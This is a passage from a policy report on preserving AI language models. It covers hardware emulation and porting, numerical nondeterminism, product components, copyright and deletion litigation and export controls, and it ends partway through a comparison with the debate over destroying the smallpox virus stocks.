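Demand for these services varies widely. In *Before It All Arrives*, Jason Scott passed on an estimate that two million people had played games at the Internet Archive in three days. *Using EAASI to Expand Access at Yale* (Fox, Gates and Hagenmaier, 2026) reports that Yale's librarians fulfilled three requests through EaaSI between 2021 and April 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference in demand, because the Internet Archive's games start with one click, while a Yale reader has to know that the material exists and ask for it. Staff may then have to identify the right program, find a legitimate copy on eBay and test it on several emulated computers. Researchers have sometimes had to move on before the staff could finish, according to notes that Andy Jackson of the Digital Preservation Coalition published from a 2026 event.

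Yale's team now concentrates on teaching. In October 2025 about 20 film students used EaaSI at the same time to explore *Puppet Motel*, a 1995 CD-ROM by the artist Laurie Anderson. In April 2026 a second class read Word documents from the papers of L. Paul Bremer, who ran the American-led occupation authority in Iraq.

Grants paid for most of EaaSI's development. The Mellon Foundation's *EaaSI (Emulation-as-a-Service Infrastructure)* (2020) records a two-year award of $750,000, and the Sloan Foundation gave $500,000 in 2022. The grants ended in 2024, and Yale now runs EaaSI as a continuing service with a three-person specialist unit. Its wider support is shrinking, because the Software Preservation Network, an American membership organisation that had brought EaaSI's research partners into its programme, began a twelve-month closure in March 2026. Sanders (2026), in *Organization Update*,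 attributed the closure to changes in membership, rising costs and financial pressure on universities and cultural organisations.

Olive started with two grants totalling $897,000, according to the Olive Archive (2012). By April 2014 it had 17 virtual machines, but software licences allowed only its research collaborators to use them. Both projects found it easier to raise money to build a system than to keep it running, and a model archive should expect the same.

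### Why imitating the chips is too slow

Emulators of old home computers work well because the machines were slow. The chips that run large AI models are among the fastest in use, so an ordinary processor emulating one runs far more slowly than the original. Chip designers use simulators to study how each part of a recent chip behaves from one clock cycle to the next. According to *GainSight* (2025), these simulators can be one million to ten million times slower than the chip itself. At that rate, an answer that takes ten seconds on the real hardware would take from 116 days to more than three years.

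Future computers will be faster, but if speeds doubled every two years, a millionfold improvement would take about 40 years. The example model also needs many chips working together, so the archive would have to simulate all of them and the connections between them.

These simulators do more than an archive needs, because they imitate the chip's timing as well as its results. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that ignores timing and runs on ordinary processors, reproducing bit for bit the results of the matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia's chips. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) provides similar models for several generations of chips. Such software would be too slow for long conversations, but an archivist could use it to check whether the chip caused a discrepancy in a single calculation.

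### Keeping the old machines or rewriting the program

An archive can run a model without imitating the original chip, because any computer with enough memory can do the arithmetic. To produce each token, a language model's program multiplies lists of numbers by tables of weights, adds up the results, applies a few standard functions and repeats this through all the layers. Each weight it uses takes one multiplication and one addition, so the example model needs about 2 trillion operations per token if it uses all its weights.

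Engineers can port the model by rewriting its program for new hardware while leaving the weights unchanged. Programmers have already done this for open-weight models. In March 2023, Georgi Gerganov wrote a new program for Meta's Llama that ran on an ordinary laptop, although he heavily rounded the weights to make them fit.

Cochrane and colleagues think that rewriting old software is usually uneconomic, because there are at least 12,575 file formats and every new program would need thorough testing. They make an exception for emulators, since rewriting one can make many old programs usable again. The same exception should apply to the software that runs language models, because many models share nearly the same design and one new program could run all of those.

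The alternative is to preserve the old stack, meaning the original chips and all the software between them and the model. This gives results closest to the original service and requires no new programming, but the chips eventually fail. If 5 percent failed each year, an archive would have to start with 27 to have 16 working after ten years. A container image holds most of the supporting software, but it still depends on a driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip. Nvidia keeps the source code of its main library for multiplying matrices private, so outsiders cannot adapt it to another company's chips. Old software also stops receiving security fixes, so the archive would have to keep these machines off the internet. Olive's virtual machines do not solve the problem either. Carnegie Mellon University's *A Ladder to the Shoulders of Giants* lists support for such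 chips among the project's open questions.

A port can last much longer, but it can go wrong without anyone noticing. If an engineer slightly misreads how the model encodes word order, the new program might answer short questions well but handle long documents poorly. The recorded test that comes with the deposit should therefore include some very long texts. Somebody will also have to redo the port, or at least check it, when the next kind of hardware arrives.

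The best time to first port a model to new hardware is while the original chips still work, so that engineers can run both versions and trace any difference to its cause. After that, the archive would no longer depend on the old machines, though it could keep them until they fail.

### Why a port answers differently

Even a perfect port will not always produce the same words. Computers round after each addition because they store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the two-byte format bfloat16, which just above 1 can store only values 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

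| Order of addition | First step | Second step | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043 | 1.0078 |
| 1 and 0.0016 first | 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, stored as 1 | 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027 | 1 |

A large model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates. Chips save time by splitting a long sum into pieces, computing the pieces in parallel and combining the results. Different chips split the sum differently, and Nvidia does not document how its multiplying units round intermediate results. Providers also process users' requests together in batches to save money, and the split can change with the size of the batch, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service was.

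These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of one model on the same question, with the program always choosing the most likely token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent, so the two texts diverged from that point.

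Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied most for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, which is fewer than three problems. The length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 1 point. When the team used four bytes for every number, the variation disappeared on the competition problems and nearly disappeared on the larger set.

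A year later, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three small models on three types of Nvidia chip for *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). They gave each model four sets of problems, which made 12 combinations of model and problem set. The table shows how many problems led to different text on at least one pair of chips.

| Method of calculation | Problems with different text |
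|---|---|
| Two-byte weights and two-byte arithmetic, the models' default | 31 to 100 percent |
| Two-byte weights and four-byte arithmetic, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues proposed | 0 to 0.51 percent |
| The same, with a fixed order for the largest sums | 0 in 11 combinations, 0.08 percent in the other |

The 0.08 percent was a single problem, which Cooper and colleagues traced to a step whose order they had not fixed. They also found that extra precision alone will never eliminate the differences. Near-ties are common enough that making rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed words only about ten times rarer.

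Both studies used models less than a hundredth the size of the example model. Cooper and colleagues ran each model on a single chip and did not test other manufacturers' hardware, which an archive may well be using in 2060. A model spread over 16 chips also has more sums that must be done in the same order. The results are good evidence that ports will change the wording of many answers, but the percentages may differ for a model with a trillion parameters.

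An archive can use these measurements to decide whether a port is good enough. With default arithmetic, the median difference between two chips would turn an even chance between two words into 51.6 percent against 48.4. A reviewer should tolerate differences of a few percentage points in the probabilities of closely matched words, but look for a mistake if the differences are much larger or are all in the same direction.

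The archive could prepare a stricter check while the original machines still work. Engineers could run a small set of test texts through the model using standard 32-bit arithmetic, with every sum in a documented order, and record the results. Engineers with later chips that follow the same arithmetic standard could then repeat the calculation, which should produce identical bits. Any difference would mean a mistake in the port. The calculation would be slow, but the archive would need it only for testing.

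A good port reproduces the range of answers the model was likely to give, which is enough for most historical questions. It does not recover the exact words that a particular user received in 2025. The developer could not have guaranteed the same words even the next day, because the request would have been batched with different requests from other users.

### Memory for a trillion parameters

A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The example model's 2,000 gigabytes of weights therefore need two servers. Rounding each weight to one byte would halve the requirement.

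| Format | Weights | Servers of eight chips | Memory left for conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2,000 GB | 2 | 256 GB |
| One byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 1 | 128 GB |

Storing each weight in one byte produces a different model. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a common method divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and there are 127 steps on each side of zero, each step is about 0.0039. A weight of 0.0100 becomes 0.0118, and a weight of 0.0015 becomes zero. The rounded model may score almost as well on standard tests, but a researcher who found a rare behaviour in it could not tell whether the developer's training or the archive's rounding had caused it.

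Archivists can make the one-byte version from the two-byte version but can't reverse the process, so they should store the two-byte version. Readers could use the one-byte version for exploratory work and repeat important results on the two-byte original. If the developer served a rounded version to the public, the archive should have that version too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions research that compared a service's outputs to detect a switch to a cheaper or less precise model, so outsiders may be able to find out which version a developer was serving.

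An archive can also run a model without special chips if its users can wait. A large server can hold 3 terabytes of ordinary memory. If it reads 500 gigabytes a second, it needs four seconds per token to go through 2 terabytes of weights, or 33 minutes for an answer of 500 tokens. It could answer about 43 questions a day, one at a time, and a model that uses only some of its weights for each token would be faster. Such a service would be too slow to sell commercially, but a historian could submit 40 questions and have the answers within a day.

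### The weights are not the product

Most people who used GPT-4 or Claude used a product built around the model. The product could include web search and a memory of earlier conversations, as well as system prompts and safety filters.

The standard template for one of the Llama models that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When their runs extended over two days, the change in date alone altered the text for up to 37.6 percent of the problems. A historian who runs an old model in 2060 should therefore set the date to the day she is studying.

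Emulation cannot restore everything a program depends on, such as other users or a company's servers. Cambridge University Library acquired a world in the video game Minecraft that more than 1,000 members of the university had used during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to notes Jackson published. Library staff can still open the world, but it has no other players and runs only with Microsoft's software. Cochrane and colleagues point out that many phone apps are little more than a front end for distant servers and stop working when the servers close, which is also true of chatbot apps.

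| Part of the product | What an archive could keep | What is probably gone |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The dated texts | Versions that nobody saved |
| Tools | Their code and instructions | The outside services they used, as they were then |
| Web search | Copies of some web pages | The results for a given question on a given day |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Records that individual users donate | Everyone else's |
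| Safety filters | Copies, if the developer hands them over | Versions that the developer replaced and deleted |
| Automatic choice of model | The rules for choosing | Which model answered a particular message |

Newer products have more of these parts. In *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, the historian and librarian Dan Cohen (2026) examined Claude Science, an Anthropic product that connects the company's models to scientific journals and databases. It also uses "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of research, and can run several AI agents at once. Cohen thinks archivists could easily save the skills, because they are short text files. A list of connected databases is much less useful, since it does not record which articles the system read. For each result, Claude Science saves the code, a description of the work and the conversation behind it, and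 Cohen would like libraries to collect such records.

Cohen doubts that anyone will be able to recreate a researcher's whole setup in 50 years, or perhaps even in five, and he is probably right about the databases and search results. He also doubts that archivists can emulate or convert the models themselves. That is too pessimistic if they have a model's weights and documentation, because porting it mostly takes careful programming.

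With the weights and a good port, a historian could still learn a great deal about the model itself, including which factual questions it could answer, which languages it handled badly, how it described politicians, and whether it could do the tasks its developer advertised. Studies of the model would be easiest to check if they had recorded their prompts and settings and used the API without web search.

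She could also test a shocking chatbot answer quoted in an old newspaper by feeding the question and answer to the model and reading off the probability of each successive word. A high probability throughout would make the report believable. If some words were almost impossible, the newspaper might have altered them, or the product might have used another model or added instructions that have since been lost. She could not determine from the weights alone which of these had happened, or whether a filter would have kept the answer from the user.

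## Copyright, deletion orders and other legal exposure

An archive needs a legal right to back up a model, port it to new hardware or load it for a historian, because each of these makes a copy. A deposit agreement can settle the developer's rights, but it can't bind songwriters whose lyrics the model can repeat, people whose personal details are in the training data, or a government that wants the weights to stay in the country.

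### What preservation bodies may copy

Section 108 of the US Copyright Act lets libraries and archives copy works they hold without the copyright owner's permission. To qualify, they must not seek a commercial advantage, and they must be open to the public or at least to outside researchers in the field. A library can make up to three copies of an unpublished work for preservation, for security or for researchers at another library. It can also make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is damaged, lost or in an obsolete format, if it can't buy a new one at a fair price. Readers can use digital copies of either kind only on the premises.

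The weights of a closed model probably count as unpublished under section 108, as they do for legal deposit. The section's rule for unpublished works would then apply, but section 108 doesn't override any contract the library signed when it acquired the work, so a developer could use the deposit agreement to forbid what the section otherwise allows. Copyright may not protect weights at all, because American law requires a human author and an automatic process sets the numbers. No American court seems to have decided this question, and an archive that relied on this argument would still have to keep any promise of confidentiality.

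A different American rule, section 1201, forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* explains. In 2018 library groups won an exemption for preserving software. In 2021 they won the right to give one user at a time remote access to preserved programs other than games, according to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which represented them.

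The groups then asked for permission to offer remote access to out-of-print games and to let several people use a program at once. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused both requests. The Register found that supporters had not shown that simultaneous use was likely to be fair (D'Angelo, 2025, *US Copyright Office Denies Exemption in the DMCA*). The Office clarified that a library with several legally owned copies of a program could serve that many users. Opponents had warned that remote access to games would create an online arcade. The industry's trade association welcomed the decision as confirming that "the current level of video game preservation is appropriate" (statement reproduced by infoDOCKET), although 87 percent of classic games are no longer on sale.

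Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, and the new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The Office published its proposals on 28 October and has been collecting comments on them. The Software Preservation Network, which campaigned for the exemptions in all three earlier rounds, will probably have closed before the new ones take effect.

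For a model archive, these exemptions matter mainly for the software needed to run the weights. A developer can hand over its own files without locks, but a commercial program that checks for a valid licence at startup could stop the whole system from running in 2060 if nobody is left to issue one. The exemptions cover only programs the library acquired lawfully, so they do not help an archive obtain a closed model from an unwilling developer.

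European law allows more copying. Article 6 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let publicly accessible libraries, museums and archives copy anything in their permanent collections, in any format, as far as preservation requires. It covers computer programs and has no three-copy limit. Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict this right unenforceable, so a developer could not remove it in a deposit agreement, though it could in the United States. Article 6 allows only copying, so a library needs some other right before it can let anyone use the copies.

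### Preserving and lending: the Internet Archive's lawsuits

Two American lawsuits against the Internet Archive show that giving people access to a collection can carry much more legal risk than storing it. The Archive had scanned printed books and lent the scans, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library held. When Covid-19 closed libraries in March 2020, the Archive dropped that limit for about 12 weeks. In June, Hachette and three other publishers sued over 127 books.

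A federal judge ruled for the publishers in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in September 2024. The appeals court held that lending the scans was not fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses, even when the Archive lent only one scan for each printed copy. It reasoned that the scans served the same purpose as the originals and could replace the e-books that publishers license to libraries. The Archive agreed to pay an undisclosed sum and to stop lending books that the publishers sell electronically. By its own count it withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending, but it did not have to destroy its scans.

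The second case concerned the Great 78 Project, through which the Archive put more than 400,000 recordings from fragile 78 rpm discs online for anyone to play or download. Universal, Sony and other record companies sued in August 2023 and listed 2,749 recordings. Damages could have reached about $412 million, at the maximum of $150,000 a work for deliberate infringement. The companies also sued Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, and the engineer who had digitised the discs. The two sides settled in September 2025 on confidential terms, so no court decided whether the copying was lawful.

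Under American law, a court must waive statutory damages if a non-profit library copied a work in the reasonable belief that this was fair use. The waiver covers copying the work but not distributing or performing it. A model archive would therefore be safest while it only stored the weights. Controlled access would be less risky than distributing copies of the weights, but it would still carry some risk because the model can reproduce other people's work.

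### Is a model a copy of its training data?

Two courts gave apparently opposite answers in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had produced in response to simple prompts. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Munich Regional Court held on 11 November that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters and that this was copying under German law, regardless of how the memorisation worked.

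European law allows people to copy works for computer analysis, known as text and data mining. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court accepted that this exception covers assembling the training data but not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the song lyrics at issue and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI has appealed.

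The order is a problem for preservation because it concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two OpenAI models that people have most wanted to save. It binds only OpenAI, but a Munich library that stored GPT-4o would be doing much the same thing. The library might argue that the EU's preservation exception covers the lyrics as part of the model it holds. No court appears to have tested that argument, and GEMA would reply that a library can't preserve a copy that OpenAI had no right to make.

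The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It found that two versions of Suno's model contained six songs. GEMA had entered each song's title, lyrics and style but nothing about its melody, and Suno still produced recognisable versions, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. Suno has said it will appeal too.

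In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It still argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that it had to contain a copy of the work, and found that Stable Diffusion did not store any of Getty's pictures.

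The judges in the GEMA and Getty cases described model weights differently, but they also had different evidence, so the rulings don't contradict each other as directly as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests. GEMA showed that it could get the lyrics out of the model. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures and said it didn't need to, according to the judgment quoted in Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). An English judge who saw GPT-4o produce a whole song could find that the model was a copy without departing from the Getty ruling.

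Getty has permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reported that the judge said the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A Getty win in this appeal may harm an archive more than most developers. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brought weights into the UK only for the downloadable version of its model, because the web version runs on servers abroad. A developer could therefore avoid liability by serving British customers from another country, but a British archive could not, because its purpose is to hold the weights. It would infringe if it imported weights that it knew, or had reason to believe, were an infringing copy, and it could hardly claim ignorance after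 a judgment against the model.

Guidance from the EU's highest court may take longer. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, said on 3 November 2026 that the questions about training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google were hypothetical, so the court should not answer them. He added that the data-mining exception would in principle permit training on lawfully accessed works whose owners had not opted out, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026). His opinion does not bind the court, and a ruling that training is lawful would not by itself settle whether a model that can reproduce a song is a copy of it.

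An archive that ran a model for readers would also be responsible for some of its answers. In both German cases the court held the company that operated the model responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt. The archive could block long quotations with a filter, but historians want to see the model's unfiltered output. Supervised access for a few researchers, with a ban on publishing long extracts, would reduce the legal risk without altering the model.

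### Personal data and orders to delete models

Language models can also memorise facts about private people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, but European regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that language models do not store it. In December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said this has to be judged case by case, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant.

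The Board also said that an organisation using a model trained by another should make an appropriate check on whether the training broke the law. An archive would be in this position, so it should ask the developer for records of where the training data came from, even though it doesn't want the data itself. The Board added that a regulator could order an offender to erase an unlawfully trained model.

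The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy several times. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed from its users' pictures. In 2022 it required Weight Watchers, then called WW, to delete any models it had built from data collected from children without parental consent. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the most worrying for archives. Rite Aid had to delete photographs from its face-recognition system and any algorithms it had developed from them. It also had to tell third parties to delete their copies, and an archive with a donated copy would be one of those third parties.

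These were specialised systems, and no regulator or court seems to have ordered the destruction of a major language model. The New York Times asked for such an order when it sued OpenAI in December 2023. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors and to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but it could keep its models. Judges may well hesitate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars when only a small part of its training data is at issue. But a developer has less reason to fight to keep a retired model, because it earns nothing.

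Developers have alternatives to deletion. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to remove the effects of particular data from a model. The table lists three of them and what each would leave for an archive.

| Method | How it works | Guarantee that the effect has gone | What the archive could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer discards the weights and trains again without the data | Certain | A different model |
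| Selective forgetting | The developer estimates how the data changed the weights and reverses it, often adding random noise | Only probable | An altered version |
| Compartmentalisation | The developer trains separate parts on separate data from the start, then deletes the affected part | Certain | Everything except that part |

All four researchers worked at Amazon, which has an interest in alternatives to deletion, but they are frank about the drawbacks. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and selective forgetting in one is hard to verify. Compartmentalisation works only if the developer planned for it, and it can make the model less accurate.

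An altered version of a model may be good enough for a company that wants to keep selling it, but it is much less useful to a historian. Someone investigating whether GPT-4o revealed private addresses in 2025 needs the version in use at the time, because testing a cleaned copy would give a false answer. In such a case, no method of altering the weights can satisfy both a duty to preserve and a duty to delete.

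Under the GDPR, an organisation can refuse to erase data that it needs for archiving in the public interest if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The exception applies most clearly to archives with a legal duty to acquire and keep records. A private foundation that accepts donated models would have a weaker claim. American law has no general equivalent for FTC orders, but an independent archive could argue that an order did not bind it if it already held its copy and did not help the developer evade the order.

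Legislators could let courts order an archived copy sealed instead of destroyed. The archive would keep the weights offline, and nobody could run them without the court's permission. This seems a fair compromise for a model that has memorised song lyrics, since a sealed copy does not compete with anyone's music. It is harder to defend for a model trained on intimate or abusive images, because the victims may reasonably want no copy to exist. An archive should also refuse any model that a developer deposits because the developer expects a deletion order.

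### Export controls and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. Sending a controlled file abroad is an export, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as one too. If model weights were controlled, an archive might need a government licence to send a backup overseas or to let a foreign engineer test the model.

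The United States briefly had such a rule. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exempted open-weight models. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, the trillion-parameter model would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens if it used all its weights for each token. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department said that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. No general replacement rule for weights appears to be in force.

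Claude Fable 5 was suspended despite the lack of a general rule. Anthropic released it and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, in June 2026. On 12 June, days after the launch, the government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not easily sort its customers by nationality.

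The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities, and considered the problem narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. According to Willison, Anthropic said on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

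With one letter, the government cut off customers around the world from a released Anthropic model in an evening, which it could not have done with an open-weight model. It did not tell Anthropic to delete anything, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

A similar letter to an American archive could exclude its foreign staff and readers immediately. It could also stop the archive from sending the weights to the foreign successor custodian named in the sample deposit agreement. Sending them in advance would solve that problem only if the government allowed the export, which it would be least likely to do for the most capable models. An archive could reduce the disruption by training enough staff who are nationals of its own country to look after the collection, and by asking for export permission when it signs the agreement rather than in an emergency.

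### Who bears each risk

The table shows which of these risks a contract or a new statute could remove.

| Exposure | Who bears it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own rights in the code and weights | Archive | Contract: a licence to preserve, port and run the model |
| Locks on the developer's files | Archive | Contract: the developer deposits the files without locks |
| Locks on other companies' software | Archive | Statute, or a renewed exemption |
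| Other people's works memorised in the weights | Both | Statute; a contract can only decide who pays |
| Answers that reproduce those works | Whoever runs the model, so the archive after the transfer | Statute; rules for readers can reduce the risk |
| Personal data in the weights | Both | Statute, most easily for an archive with a legal duty to keep records |
| An order to delete the model | Developer first, then the archive if the order reaches third parties | Statute, if it allows a sealed copy |
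| Export controls | Both | Neither, reliably: a government can grant a licence and later withdraw it |

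## Whether a dangerous model should be kept: the smallpox comparison

The legal risks of keeping a model come mostly from what it has memorised. Some models may also be dangerous because of what they can do, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. An archive has to ask whether anybody should keep the weights of such a model. Governments have argued over a similar question since 1986, when a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended destroying the last stocks of the smallpox virus, which two laboratories still hold.

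### Four missed dates

Smallpox killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. After a worldwide vaccination campaign, the last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The variola virus, which causes smallpox, survived in laboratories.

The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and investigators never settled how it reached her.

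By the mid-1980s only two centres officially held the smallpox virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999). One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO's experts and the World Health Assembly, where its member states vote, then set a series of dates for destroying these stocks.

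| Date set in | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31 December 1993 | Scientists raised public health and research concerns |
| 1994 | 30 June 1995 | WHO's Executive Board postponed its discussion |
| 1996 | 30 June 1999, if the Assembly confirmed it | The Assembly allowed the centres to keep the virus until 2002 |
| 1999 | 2002 at the latest | The Assembly extended the period and set no new date |

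WHO hoped to use the years before 1999 to build agreement. In early 1998 it asked all 191 member states for their views. Only 79 replied, of which 74 favoured destroying the virus and one opposed it. WHO's expert committee was less united when it met in January 1999. Five members wanted to destroy the virus on schedule, two wanted to destroy it eventually and review the matter in five years, and two wanted to keep it. All nine agreed to keep cloned pieces of the virus's DNA and some killed virus for diagnostic tests.

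A new advisory committee met in December 1999 to decide which research still needed live virus. It accepted some further work but said that this should "under no circumstances" continue beyond the end of 2002, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). In May 2002 the Assembly noted that the research would not be finished in time and authorised "further, temporary, retention" (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002). VOA reported that officials gave bioterrorism as the reason. The anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five Americans months earlier.

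In 2011 Russia and the United States asked the World Health Assembly to let them keep their stocks of smallpox virus, and other countries demanded that the stocks be destroyed, in what the Pakistani newspaper Dawn called a "stormy discussion". The Assembly reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed but again set no date. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for research, and it plans a review in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

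### Who may use the virus, and who checks

Scientists may work with live variola only in the high-containment laboratories of the two centres, and they need WHO's permission. In 1999 the advisory committee proposed that a five-member group assess each request. Two of the five would come from the centres, which would give the group expertise but make it less independent. WHO also limits how much of the virus's DNA any other laboratory may hold.

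In 2007 the Assembly told WHO to inspect both centres every two years and to publish the reports after removing sensitive details. Independent experts usually visit when a laboratory has shut down for maintenance and staff have decontaminated it, because they can then enter areas that are normally hard to reach. Inspections have fallen behind this schedule at least once. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to the Russian centre between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the Covid-19 pandemic.

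The United States finished withdrawing from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In March, a letter published by Senator Kaine's office warned that leaving raised biosafety and biosecurity risks, since WHO sets the standards for both centres. WHO still inspected the Atlanta centre from 27 April to 1 May. Its inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to address lesser issues, according to WHO (2026). That is reassuring for now, but WHO cannot enter a laboratory by force, so its inspections depend on the consent of the two governments.

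### The case for keeping the virus

Supporters of keeping the virus can point to medical advances. In July 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug to treat smallpox, and in 2022 Russia approved another, NIOCH-14. Health services also have safer vaccines and better diagnostic tests than they had in 1999. Much of this work has helped against mpox, a related disease that caused about 125,000 laboratory-confirmed cases in 128 countries from 2022 to 2024. According to a 2025 WHO progress report, a few mpox patients on long treatment developed infections resistant to tecovirimat, which is a good reason to have more than one drug.

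According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), by 2018 most of the advisory committee thought that vaccine developers no longer needed live variola virus, beyond studies already approved. Members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, and a majority still wanted it for antiviral drugs. The case for keeping the virus is therefore strongest for drugs and weaker for the vaccines that would do most to stop an outbreak.

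Keeping the virus could also help defend against an attack. The American and Russian governments feared that other countries had secretly kept it as a weapon. If one of them used it, scientists could test drugs against reference samples. The two experts who favoured retention in 1999 argued more generally that nobody should rule out discoveries that a later generation might make.

### The case for destroying it

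The Birmingham death is the best evidence for destroying the virus, because it happened in a university that was studying it for good reasons. *Smallpox eradication*, a 2024 briefing by the People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, notes that inspectors keep finding things to improve at the two centres. An accident is now more dangerous in one respect than it was in 1978, because most countries have since stopped routine vaccination and far fewer people are immune.

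In 2014, government staff preparing to move a laboratory found 16 old, forgotten vials, labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it, in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. Six contained virus that could still grow. The United States had believed for decades that all its smallpox was in Atlanta. Witnesses from WHO later watched the vials being destroyed.

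Destruction would also set a norm that no government may hold the virus, so anyone found with it would have no lawful excuse. Before the Assembly's 2014 meeting, Gareth Williams, a medical historian at the University of Bristol, called for total destruction (Medical Xpress, 2014). The exception for two powerful countries is hard to defend to the others, particularly when the research never seems to end. In People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, three campaign groups argued that the number of approved projects should have been "declining towards zero" after a major review in 2011 but was rising. They thought the need for genetic sequencing had already been met. A later WHO presentation lists the sequencing of dozens more samples in the programme for 2020 to 2023.

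In January 2018 a journal published a paper by scientists who had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. Both sides of the debate over destroying the official smallpox stocks could cite it. If somebody might one day recreate smallpox, destroying the stocks would not remove the threat, and doctors would still need better drugs. But scientists would also have less reason to keep live virus just in case, because they might be able to recreate it if they needed it.

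### Häggström's objection to keeping every model

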